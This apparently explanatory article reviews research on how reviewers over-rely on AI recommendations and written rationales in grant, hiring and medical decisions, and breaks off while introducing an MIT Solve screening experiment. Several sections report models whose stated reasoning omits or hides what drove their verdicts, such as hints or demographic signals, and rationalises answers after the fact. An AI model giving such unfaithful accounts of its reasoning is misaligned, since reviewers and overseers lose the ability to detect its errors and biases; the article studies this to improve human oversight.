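# How organisations safeguard subjective decisions against over-reliance on AI explanations

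## AI recommendations, written rationales and human review

Many organisations now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do a first reading of grant proposals, job applications and case files. The system recommends a decision on each case and gives written reasons, and a member of staff then makes or approves the decision. Organisations keep a person in the process because they assume that someone who can read the reasons can also catch the mistakes. Whether that is true depends on how the system produces its reasons and how the person uses them.

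In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a foundation that funds clean-water projects receives 2,000 proposals for 40 grants. One comes from a small team that wants to put cheap sensors into village wells. Software sends the proposal and the foundation's criteria to a language model, which returns a verdict on each criterion. The verdicts are that a working prototype exists but the proposal isn't good enough for a full reading. The model also returns a confidence of 85% and a paragraph of reasons: the maintenance plan is thin, the team has underestimated the cost of replacing batteries, and similar sensors are already on the market. A programme officer reads the paragraph, skims the proposal for two minutes and rejects it.

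The *recommendation* is the system's proposed verdict, score or rank for a case, and the *rationale* is the written reasons for it. If the officer had seen the "no" without the paragraph, she would have had a *black-box recommendation*. She is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the AI output and makes or approves the decision. Whether the team has a prototype is an *objective criterion*, because anyone can check the facts, for example by phoning the team. Whether a proposal is good enough for a full reading is a *subjective criterion*, because it calls for judgement.

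Now suppose the rejection was a mistake. No fact can show this, so the foundation needs to score the decision against a *reference verdict*, usually the judgement of an independent panel of experts. If the panel would have advanced the proposal, the rejection is a *false negative*. Advancing a proposal the panel would have rejected is a *false positive*.

Other terms describe how the officer responded to the recommendation. Following a wrong one is *over-reliance*, rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*, and correctly rejecting a wrong one is a *productive override*. An officer who overruled the system at random would make some productive overrides without having any *discernment*, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. To measure discernment, the foundation can place *seeded cases*, test cases with a known wrong recommendation, among the ordinary ones. It can also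 change what the officer reads, for instance by showing a *two-sided rationale*, in which the system writes reasons for and against its recommendation.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may distrust the system and still click "reject" because sixty more files are waiting. One cause they list is *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence, including one's own reading, and to search less after seeing that output. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong output or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The bias is much older than language models, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent and persuasive prose makes it more dangerous.

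### How a language model produces a rationale

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The "no", the sentence about batteries and the "85%" were all generated this way. Finding out whether verdicts marked 85% are right 85% of the time requires comparing a batch of them with reference verdicts, and Ibrahim and colleagues judge current models unable to express uncertainty reliably.

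If a model has to give its verdict first and answers "no", the natural continuation is a case against the proposal. When the reasons come first, they become part of the text from which the model computes the verdict, and they can change it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports such a change in a test using CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a description of the company Meta in the prompt and only a yes or no as the output, three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9% between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. The gap disappeared when the models had to write reasoning before the answer, but it came back when they were also told to pass only the top 10% of candidates.

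Developers train so-called reasoning models to work through a problem at length in writing, in what is known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Depending on the product, the user sees all of this text, a summary or none of it, so the rationale a reviewer reads may be a short text that follows a much longer hidden one.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the rationales a model writes for its outputs should not be called explanations. Sarkar points out that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the reply is another run of the same text generation, and that asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt makes no essential difference. The model has no record of the internal calculations that led to its answer. Its rationale has the form of a justification because its training text contains many justifications.

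Sarkar contrasts this with older explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which list the weight of each input. LIME makes many small changes to a case's inputs, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the case's output and the average output and divides it among the inputs. For a loan model, either method might show that income raised the score slightly and existing debt lowered it a lot. These weights are approximations, and a long list of them can confuse a reader. But they come from the model's behaviour, and an analyst can test them by changing the debt figure and running the model again. A rationale written by a model is not guaranteed to reflect the model's behaviour in this way.

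A *faithful rationale* states what actually produced the recommendation, while a plausible one only sounds as if it does. Factual accuracy is different from both. In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) give the example of a film service that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked this one, but tells the user that it chose the film for its spy hero. The film does have a spy hero, so the explanation is factually accurate but unfaithful. Similarly, all three complaints about the well sensors could be correct even if the team's informal English was the actual reason for the "no".

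### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

In the most common test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher infers that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions, and recorded 10,276 switches. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size made little difference. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that exerted social pressure. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged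 it.

These rates are rough. Young found a rate of 74.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which he set out to extend, found 39%. The difference is probably due in part to Young's blunter hints. The rate also depends on which automatic classifier assesses the reasoning texts. For hints that invoked an expert, one classifier counted 53.9% of the texts as acknowledging the hint and another counted 97.3%.

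Another result from the same experiment matters more to a reviewer who sees only the final answer, because that answer would usually not mention the hint. Young counted keywords separately in the hidden reasoning and the visible answers, and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, although a short answer may also just leave out most of the reasoning.

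Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention the hints in hint tests significantly more often than ordinary models do, so older, more pessimistic results may not apply to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, while a text may also mention a hint that did not affect the answer. Hint tests also use multiple-choice questions with planted answers, which organisations do not use to screen proposals.

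Karvonen and Marks tested models on realistic decisions about which job applicants to interview. Where interview rates differed by race or gender, they searched the models' written justifications and found none that mentioned either. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. None of the reasoning text acknowledged this.

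*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for factors that sway a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. The software proposes possible factors, writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and counts the cases in which the verdict flips. It flags a factor if the flips run significantly more often in one direction and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of them. Across hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, the flagged factors shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Most concerned gender or ethnicity, and those shifts favoured women and minorities. Some concerned style, such as a formal tone in loan applications, which raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two models without appearing as a reason.

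Effects of this size leave most verdicts unchanged, and many other influential factors did appear in the reasoning. The software's edits may also alter more than the factor in question. Still, the experiments show that reading rationales will not reveal unstated influences. To find a preference for polished English, the foundation would have to submit the same proposal in two styles.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activity to see when it reaches an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded this activity in five small models just before any reasoning appeared, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from it. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.69 to 0.88 on logic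 puzzles. On questions about whether a social behaviour is acceptable, it scored 0.993 to 0.998, which means it could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning.

When the researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer, the verdict often flipped and the written reasoning supported the new one. In one example, the reasoning justified a false verdict with the statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning models deciding whether to call an outside tool. The intervention flipped between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new choice.

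Some reasoning does take place before a model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found early answers in two large models mainly on easy recall questions, and genuine reasoning on hard scientific ones. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision was nearly unreadable for the first three quarters of its reasoning and became clear only at the end. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions, about probing in general, that an answer a probe can read may not be final. Cox and colleagues' own data support this, since on one task every model changed more than half of its answers when the researchers swapped in a misleading chain of reasoning.

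The best evidence in favour of rationales comes from a test of what a reader can do with them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed one AI model another model's answer to a case, such as whether an employee would soon resign, and asked it to predict the answer to a slightly different case. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

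(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation reduces errors by 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. That small advantage is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's view that such explanations cannot reflect the process behind the answer at all.

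In the same experiment, between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. That experiment used only models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested human users, with results that Mayne and colleagues describe as positive. Together, the experiments support treating a rationale as partial evidence about what produced a recommendation. Faithfulness varies so much between models and tasks that an organisation cannot apply a published rate to its own system.

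### Why organisations want rationales

Despite these doubts, an organisation would lose a good deal by showing recommendations without rationales. The most practical use of a rationale is to check for errors. If the reason given for rejecting the well sensors is a missing maintenance budget and the officer finds one on page nine, she has caught a mistake that a bare "no" would have hidden. This works even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation, because she is checking a statement about the proposal. Sarkar accepts that generated arguments can help people evaluate an output, provided the interface does not present them as an account of how the model works.

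Written rationales also help with appeals. A rejected applicant who asks why is owed an answer, and a foundation that has only a score must reread the proposal to find one. Faithfulness matters here because if the rationale omits what decided the case, the applicant will spend effort correcting the wrong thing. Laws on AI and online platforms, including the EU's AI Act, also call for transparency and human oversight.

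Staff are more willing to work with a system that gives reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues list a lack of interpretability as one cause of distrust, which leads people to ignore accurate recommendations. Removing rationales to curb over-reliance could therefore increase under-reliance. However, experiments have found that reasons can also make people more likely to agree with wrong recommendations.

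### Why subjective criteria are the hard case

On an objective criterion, a wrong rationale eventually contradicts a fact. If the system states that the team has no prototype, a photograph can disprove it. On a subjective criterion, every sentence of the rationale can be true and the verdict still wrong, because the verdict depends on how much weight each point should get. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application. The versions had identical finances and differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a factor in either rationale, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would have found nothing to correct.

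Rationales also appear to be less faithful on questions of this kind. In the prediction test, explanations removed 42.8% of avoidable errors on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma Mayne and colleagues report, GPT-5.2 let the car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated principle was that one should not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Karvonen and Marks suspect a similar problem in CV screening. They suggest that a model has to write out its working when it needs that reasoning to solve a problem, but that it can reach a screening verdict without such working and easily write a plausible justification afterwards. The near-perfect probe scores on social acceptability are consistent with this account. However, none of these experiments used grant proposals, and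 quick judgements about manners or runaway cars differ greatly from an assessment of a twenty-page plan.

Over-reliance is also harder to detect here. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most research on it has concerned fields such as medicine and programming, where outcomes or technical tests show who was right. For the well sensors, the foundation can only compare decisions with the reference verdict. Obtaining one takes several experts many hours, the experts may disagree, and few organisations will do it for more than a sample of cases. The officer reviewing the proposal has no reference verdict. She would have to read the proposal in full to find out whether "not good enough for a full reading" is correct.

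## How a written rationale changes a reviewer's judgement

A programme officer who reads an AI's rationale that "the maintenance plan is thin" may agree with the rejection for several reasons. The rationale is well written, so she assumes the system is competent. It is coherent, so she feels she understands the case. She could use it as the reason in the rejection letter. It also seems to cover the main points, so she skims the proposal instead of reading it. An organisation would want to know which of these reasons applies, because the remedies differ. For instance, plainer prose might make the system seem less competent, but it wouldn't make her read more of the proposal.

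Most experiments record only whether people followed the recommendation, so why they did or didn't has to be inferred from details of the design. Nearly all of them also use factual tasks, such as diagnosing an illness, so applying their results to subjective criteria requires a further inference.

### More agreement with right and wrong recommendations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of an AI recommendation alone with those of a recommendation plus an explanation. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI system made a recommendation for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence.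 Other groups also saw a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

Correct recommendations raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points alone and by 13.4 points with a written rationale. Incorrect recommendations lowered it by 14.6 points alone and by 21.1 points with a rationale. Recommendations explained with heat maps and similar images had effects between these. Across all 12 images, the rationale group still gained the most, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the recommendation alone, because most of the system's recommendations were correct. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same effects of rationales from the published version.

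Rationales do not always raise average accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people short tables of facts about a person and asked whether that person had passed a school course or earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only this recommendation, and the others also read a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

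People who read the neutral rationale followed the recommendation significantly more often than people who saw only the recommendation, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. A further breakdown suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations. This breakdown was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement.

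### Fluency as a sign of competence

People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain something they are unsure of, and listeners can use this to judge how reliable they are. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models give no such signal. A model produces its rationale from the case and its own verdict, without access to the right answer, so the rationale sounds just as assured when the verdict is wrong.

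One experiment tested the effect of written rationales on 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, the student divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o with or without a rationale, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.

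Their model of how a student should and does change her mind can be written in terms of odds:

odds on the recommended drug afterwards = odds before × (0.73 ÷ 0.0675) × *w*

The 0.73 is the chance that the system recommends this drug if it is the right one. The 0.0675 is the chance that it does so if another drug is right, which is the 27% error rate divided by the four wrong options. The weight *w* represents how persuasive the rationale is. It equals 1 when there is no rationale and exceeds 1 when there is a convincing one.

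Suppose a student has put 70 points on the right drug and 10 on a wrong one, and the system recommends the wrong one. The recommendation alone should move the wrong drug to about 55 points and the right one to 35. If the rationale doubles the recommendation's weight (*w* = 2, an illustrative value), the wrong drug gets 71 points and the right one 23. The same doubling would help the student if the recommendation were right.

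Khanna and colleagues used how far the students moved their points to calculate how accurate each student must have thought the system was. This implied accuracy was 75.8% without a rationale and 79.2% with one for wrong recommendations, and 83.9% and 88.2% for right ones. Students therefore overrated the system even without a rationale, and the rationale made them overrate it more.

One assumption of the model is that right and wrong rationales are equally convincing. A difficult case might produce both a wrong verdict and a vaguer rationale, and an alert reader could treat the vagueness as a warning. The lay people in the skin experiment seem not to have done so. Dermatologists had rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the recommendation was right, the advantage of written rationales over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations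 with low ratings. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT IMES, an institute at one of the universities involved, people found rationales more convincing when they were vague or generic. This is the best evidence that the form of a rationale persuades people independently of its content.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive writing would increase agreement, but agreement tapered off in the extremely persuasive group, perhaps because readers distrusted the exaggeration. If an ordinary competent paragraph is enough to sway a reviewer, an organisation gains little by telling the system to write in a neutral tone.

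A rationale can be persuasive without being honest. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that people revised their views about misinformation more often after reading a model's deceptive explanations than after reading honest ones. Marusich and colleagues note that the deceptive explanations could also be more persuasive than no explanation. Screening software isn't instructed to deceive, so the effect may not be the same size there. But a deceptive writer can pick whichever argument sounds best, and a model that generates its reasons after its verdict can do the same to some extent.

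Stating the system's uncertainty did not stop rationales from misleading the medical students. Half of them saw recommendations as probabilities, such as "70% drug B, 30% drug E", and the rest saw a single recommended drug. When GPT-4o was wrong, rationales lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant, among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm worse. Their figures also allow a milder reading, that probabilities gave students some protection and the rationale removed part of it. With a rationale and a wrong recommendation, students who saw probabilities kept 11.6 points on the right drug, compared with 7.3 for the others.

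### A feeling of having understood

Xu and colleagues suggest that a written rationale creates an illusion of understanding. A heat map leaves the viewer to work out why a region matters, whereas a paragraph connects an irregular border to a diagnosis, so the reader has nothing left to work out. In one of their examples, the system mistook a mole for a melanoma, and its rationale was that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole was somewhat irregular, but a reader without training could not tell how much irregularity is normal.

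People who feel that they understand should become more confident. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0.2, when a student spread the points evenly over the five drugs, to 1, when the student put them all on one. Rationales raised confidence from 0.890 to 0.922 when the recommendation was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. The rise was larger for wrong recommendations, where a reviewer most needs enough doubt to recheck the case.

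However, this measure can't separate understanding from trust. A student who moves points to the recommended drug because she thinks the system is competent will also score as more confident, whether or not she feels she has understood anything. In the skin experiment, people rated their own confidence, and rationales weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also asked for ratings but found that rationales had no substantial effect on that match. Their participants learned after every case whether they had been right. The lay people judging skin images did not get feedback in the same way, which may explain part of the difference.

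Researchers can ask about understanding and trust separately in a questionnaire. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether 12 cars were worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI system. About half also saw which features of the car had raised or lowered the estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how clear the basis of the recommendations was, how competent the system was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome.

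The explanations made the system seem clearer. People who found it clearer also tended to trust its competence more, and those who trusted it more tended to switch more often from a right first answer to a wrong recommendation. At the same level of trust, though, people who found the system clearer made fewer such switches. This suggests that a feeling of understanding harms judgement mainly by raising trust, and might otherwise help people catch errors. The finding is tentative because it rests on correlations with people's ratings, and because the explanations were lists of weights rather than prose.

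An experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) is also evidence against the idea that understanding an AI model directly makes people agree with it. As Marusich and colleagues summarise it, most people found explanations in story form more convincing than the raw output of tools such as SHAP, and the stories greatly improved people's tested understanding of the model. But the stories did not change how often people's subjective decisions matched the system's.

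### A ready-made justification

A reviewer who rejects a proposal usually has to record why. If an AI recommends rejection without giving a rationale, she has to find a reason herself and may discover that there isn't a good one. A written rationale lets her skip that search and paste the AI's reasons into the record. It also makes overruling the AI more work, because she has to write a response to those reasons.

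None of the experiments above asked participants to defend their decisions to a manager or an applicant, and those that paid for accuracy gave participants good reason to ignore a convenient but wrong justification. Rationales still increased agreement, so they can affect people who don't have to defend their decisions. In an organisation, the convenience of a ready-made justification would add to this effect.

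The nearest evidence concerns responsibility. People who found the car-pricing system clearer also held it more responsible for the outcome, and Matschak and colleagues link this to switching more often from right answers to wrong recommendations. They treat responsibility and trust as distinct attitudes in their statistical tests, which fits everyday experience, since a reviewer can doubt a system's quality and still feel that a mistake would be its fault. However, participants answered the questionnaire after assessing the 12 cars, so some may have followed the system first and held it responsible only later. A direct test would compare reviewers who must write a reason for each rejection with those who need not, and would show rationales to half of each group.

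### Less searching of the case

People could also over-rely on AI simply because they don't look at the evidence themselves. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment that almost rules this out. In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 candidates would be hired. For the first 20, participants saw ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, as if from an interview, and were told that the AI system did not have it. Participants made a decision, saw the system's recommendation, and then made a final decision, and they were paid for each correct one. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a short or a long version of the model's reasoning.

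On the last 20 candidates, the final decision matched the recommendation in 77.3% of cases without visible reasoning, 81.3% with short reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating also improved accuracy less when people saw reasoning, by 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one, compared with 18.2 with none. Some of this gap may come from the first half of the experiment, when the system was better than the people using it. Those who saw reasoning relied on the system more in that half, so they had less to gain from the extra rating. That does not explain the higher agreement on the last 20 candidates.

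Participants gave their own knowledge less weight after reading an argument they knew to be incomplete. Less searching can't explain this result, because all the information was on one screen and everyone had used it to make a decision before the recommendation appeared. This is troubling for a foundation, because much of an officer's value as a reviewer comes from what she knows from a site visit or an earlier grant.

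These experiments could hardly detect a habit of skipping pages, because a table of ratings, a photograph or a short exam question can be taken in at a glance. Reviewers may still search less when there is more to search, which could matter a great deal in a twenty-page proposal. A finding by Xu and colleagues may be a hint of this. Among physicians who read rationales, the share who gave right answers only when the system was right was 19 percentage points higher when the recommendation came before their own first answer. Physicians who saw the recommendation first may have looked less closely at the image, or they may have looked just as closely but stayed near the first answer they saw, a tendency known as anchoring.

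Decision times alone do not show how closely a reviewer examined the proposal. Marusich and colleagues timed decisions from the moment the rationale had fully appeared, and found that people took longest, with the widest variation, after extremely persuasive rationales. So rationales did not lead to snap decisions in that experiment, but people may have spent the time rereading the rationale. To find out, an organisation would have to log which parts of the proposal reviewers open, with and without a rationale on the screen.

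### What the average conceals

The figures for the medical students give a net effect. Accuracy here means the points a student put on the right drug, which one can read as the chance of a right decision. Rationales raised it from 87.4 to 93.7 when the recommendation was right and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 when it was wrong:

(0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

On average, the students did better with rationales. If the two effects stay fixed while the system's error rate *e* changes, rationales do more harm than good when 4.9 × *e* exceeds 6.3 × (1 − *e*), which happens above an error rate of 6.3 ÷ 11.2, or about 56%. Few organisations would use a system that is wrong that often, but the threshold is specific to this experiment. In the skin experiment, rationales added 4.8 points to the benefit of right recommendations and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong ones, so the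 same calculation gives a threshold of about 42%.

The calculation also gives equal weight to gaining a right decision and losing one. If the foundation considers losing one three times as bad as gaining one is good, the threshold for the medical students falls from 56% to 30%. If it considers the loss three and a half times as bad, rationales bring no net benefit at the actual error rate of 27%.

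As an illustration, if the students' figures held for 2,000 proposals, reviewers would make about 92 more right decisions on the 1,460 proposals where the system's recommendation was right, and 26 more wrong decisions on the 540 where it was wrong. These are different applicants, so those the foundation wrongly rejects gain nothing from the 92 extra right decisions. If the system's errors also fall mainly on one kind of applicant, such as teams that write informal English, the same people are harmed every year.

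Khanna and colleagues also separated the decisions by whether the student's first answer was right.

| Student's first answer | Recommendation | Accuracy without a rationale | Accuracy with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from students who changed a wrong answer because of the system, and almost all of the harm comes from students who gave up a right one because of it. Without a rationale, the students who were initially right kept much of their first judgement, and adding a rationale reduced this by 14.4 points. An organisation keeps a human reviewer largely for these cases, where a productive override was possible, and the foundation would not need the officer if it only wanted the system's average accuracy.

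The students most at risk were competent but unsure of themselves. Rationales lowered their performance by 12.4 points when the recommendation was wrong and raised it by 3.6 points when it was right, a small net loss overall. Students who were less competent but confident had a net gain of 9.9 points. These comparisons are exploratory, and the 3.6-point gain is not statistically significant, but they suggest that a cautious expert may not be the safest person to give a rationale to.

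Khanna and colleagues therefore propose showing rationales only to the less competent half, and put the net gain at 4.7 points, against 3.3 when everyone sees them. The 4.7 points appear to be the average gain among only the students who would still see rationales. If so, the average across all students would be about half that, which is less than 3.3. The group results support withholding rationales only from students who are competent but unsure, rather than from the whole upper half, though these students are hard to identify in practice.

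### When a rationale makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who follow a wrong recommendation are often making a reasonable trade-off, because checking takes effort. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task, people skip the check. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Their experiments used mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but if the system draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Explanations of this kind reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, and so did higher pay for right answers.

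One can set out the trade as a comparison. Checking is worth the effort when

effort of checking < chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss from a wrong decision

Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that the officer would spend an hour of work to avoid a wrong rejection. Reading the whole proposal would reveal any mistake, but it takes 30 minutes and is worth only a tenth of an hour, or six minutes, on average, so she doesn't read it. Now suppose the system adds a rationale saying that the proposal has no maintenance budget. Looking for the budget takes two minutes. If missing or misread facts like this cause half of the wrong recommendations, the check is worth three minutes on average, so she makes it.

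This account explains why many experiments find no such benefit. A layperson can't check a claim about the border of a mole any more easily than she can diagnose the mole, and a student who doesn't know the right drug may not know whether the rationale describes the drug's effects correctly. It also predicts that expertise will help, because an expert can check a claim against what she already knows.

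The 153 primary care physicians in the skin experiment, who had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph, partly fit this prediction. Wrong recommendations barely lowered their accuracy, with or without a rationale, and their confidence matched their accuracy better with rationales than without AI help. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Medical students who judged the same kinds of images deferred to the system more often, which suggests that the physicians did resist wrong recommendations to some extent. Adding rationales to the recommendations did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 points with recommendations alone and by 17.7 points with recommendations and rationales, a difference that was not statistically significant.

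The most favourable result for rationales comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Radiologists who read a step-by-step rationale from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a standard answer with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians to spot errors.

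Part of the step-by-step version's advantage came from better recommendations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it had to reason step by step and in 75% when it gave the standard answer. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which all the versions were right or all were wrong. That restriction also removed many of the cases where AI help could make a difference. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the standard answer 30.6% of the time. The longer rationale therefore made almost no difference to how often these experienced readers accepted errors.

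### Whether this can hold for subjective criteria

The rejection could be wrong even if all three complaints about the well sensors are true. The officer can confirm each complaint in two minutes, but if such a check reveals only one wrong recommendation in twenty, it is worth 18 seconds of her time by the calculation above. To judge how much the complaints should count, she has to read the proposal, and the rationale has not made that any quicker.

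A written rationale helps a reviewer check the factual claims behind a subjective verdict, but it is little help in checking the verdict itself. A rationale that points to particular pages may let the reviewer check slightly more. Successful checks can also mislead, since an officer who has confirmed all three factual claims in a rationale may feel that she has verified the recommendation.

A rationale can also make the officer think the system is more accurate, as it did with the medical students, so that she sees less reason to check. In the hiring experiment, the researchers had told participants what information the system lacked, so checking for it took no effort, but visible reasoning still increased their agreement with the system.

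Experience might correct her estimate if she found out which recommendations were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time. An officer who screens proposals normally works without such feedback, because she rarely learns what became of a project she rejected. Even if the project later succeeded, that would not prove that the foundation should have funded it.

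Jones and colleagues used questions with right answers, as did the experiments on skin images, prescriptions, scans and car prices. The hiring task also had right answers, although it looks subjective, because a formula determined who was hired. Over-reliance could be worse on truly subjective criteria, where no fact will contradict a wrong rationale. It could also be milder, since an officer may hold her view of a good project more firmly than a student holds a guess about a drug. Testing this requires real proposals and a reference verdict, as in an experiment with entries to MIT Solve, a competition for social innovations.

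## Screening proposals: the MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. Its staff screen every application and reject about half. Outside judges score the rest and pick finalists, who pitch to a panel of experts. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024, and the staff could no longer keep up.

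In a 2024 working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether AI could help people screen proposals. They picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries to a challenge on access to health care, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance or reject them. Screening proposals is much closer to the foundation's task than diagnosing skin images or choosing drugs.

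### How the screening worked

MIT Solve applies five criteria in order:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Is the project at least at the prototype stage?
3. Does it address the challenge question?
4. Does technology power it?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it?

A screener rejects a proposal as soon as it fails one of these criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard the first and last as subjective and the middle three as objective, and Lane and colleagues adopted that division. The division is rough, because the first criterion includes whether an application is in English, which anyone can check, and the objective ones include whether a project addresses a broad challenge, which takes some judgement.

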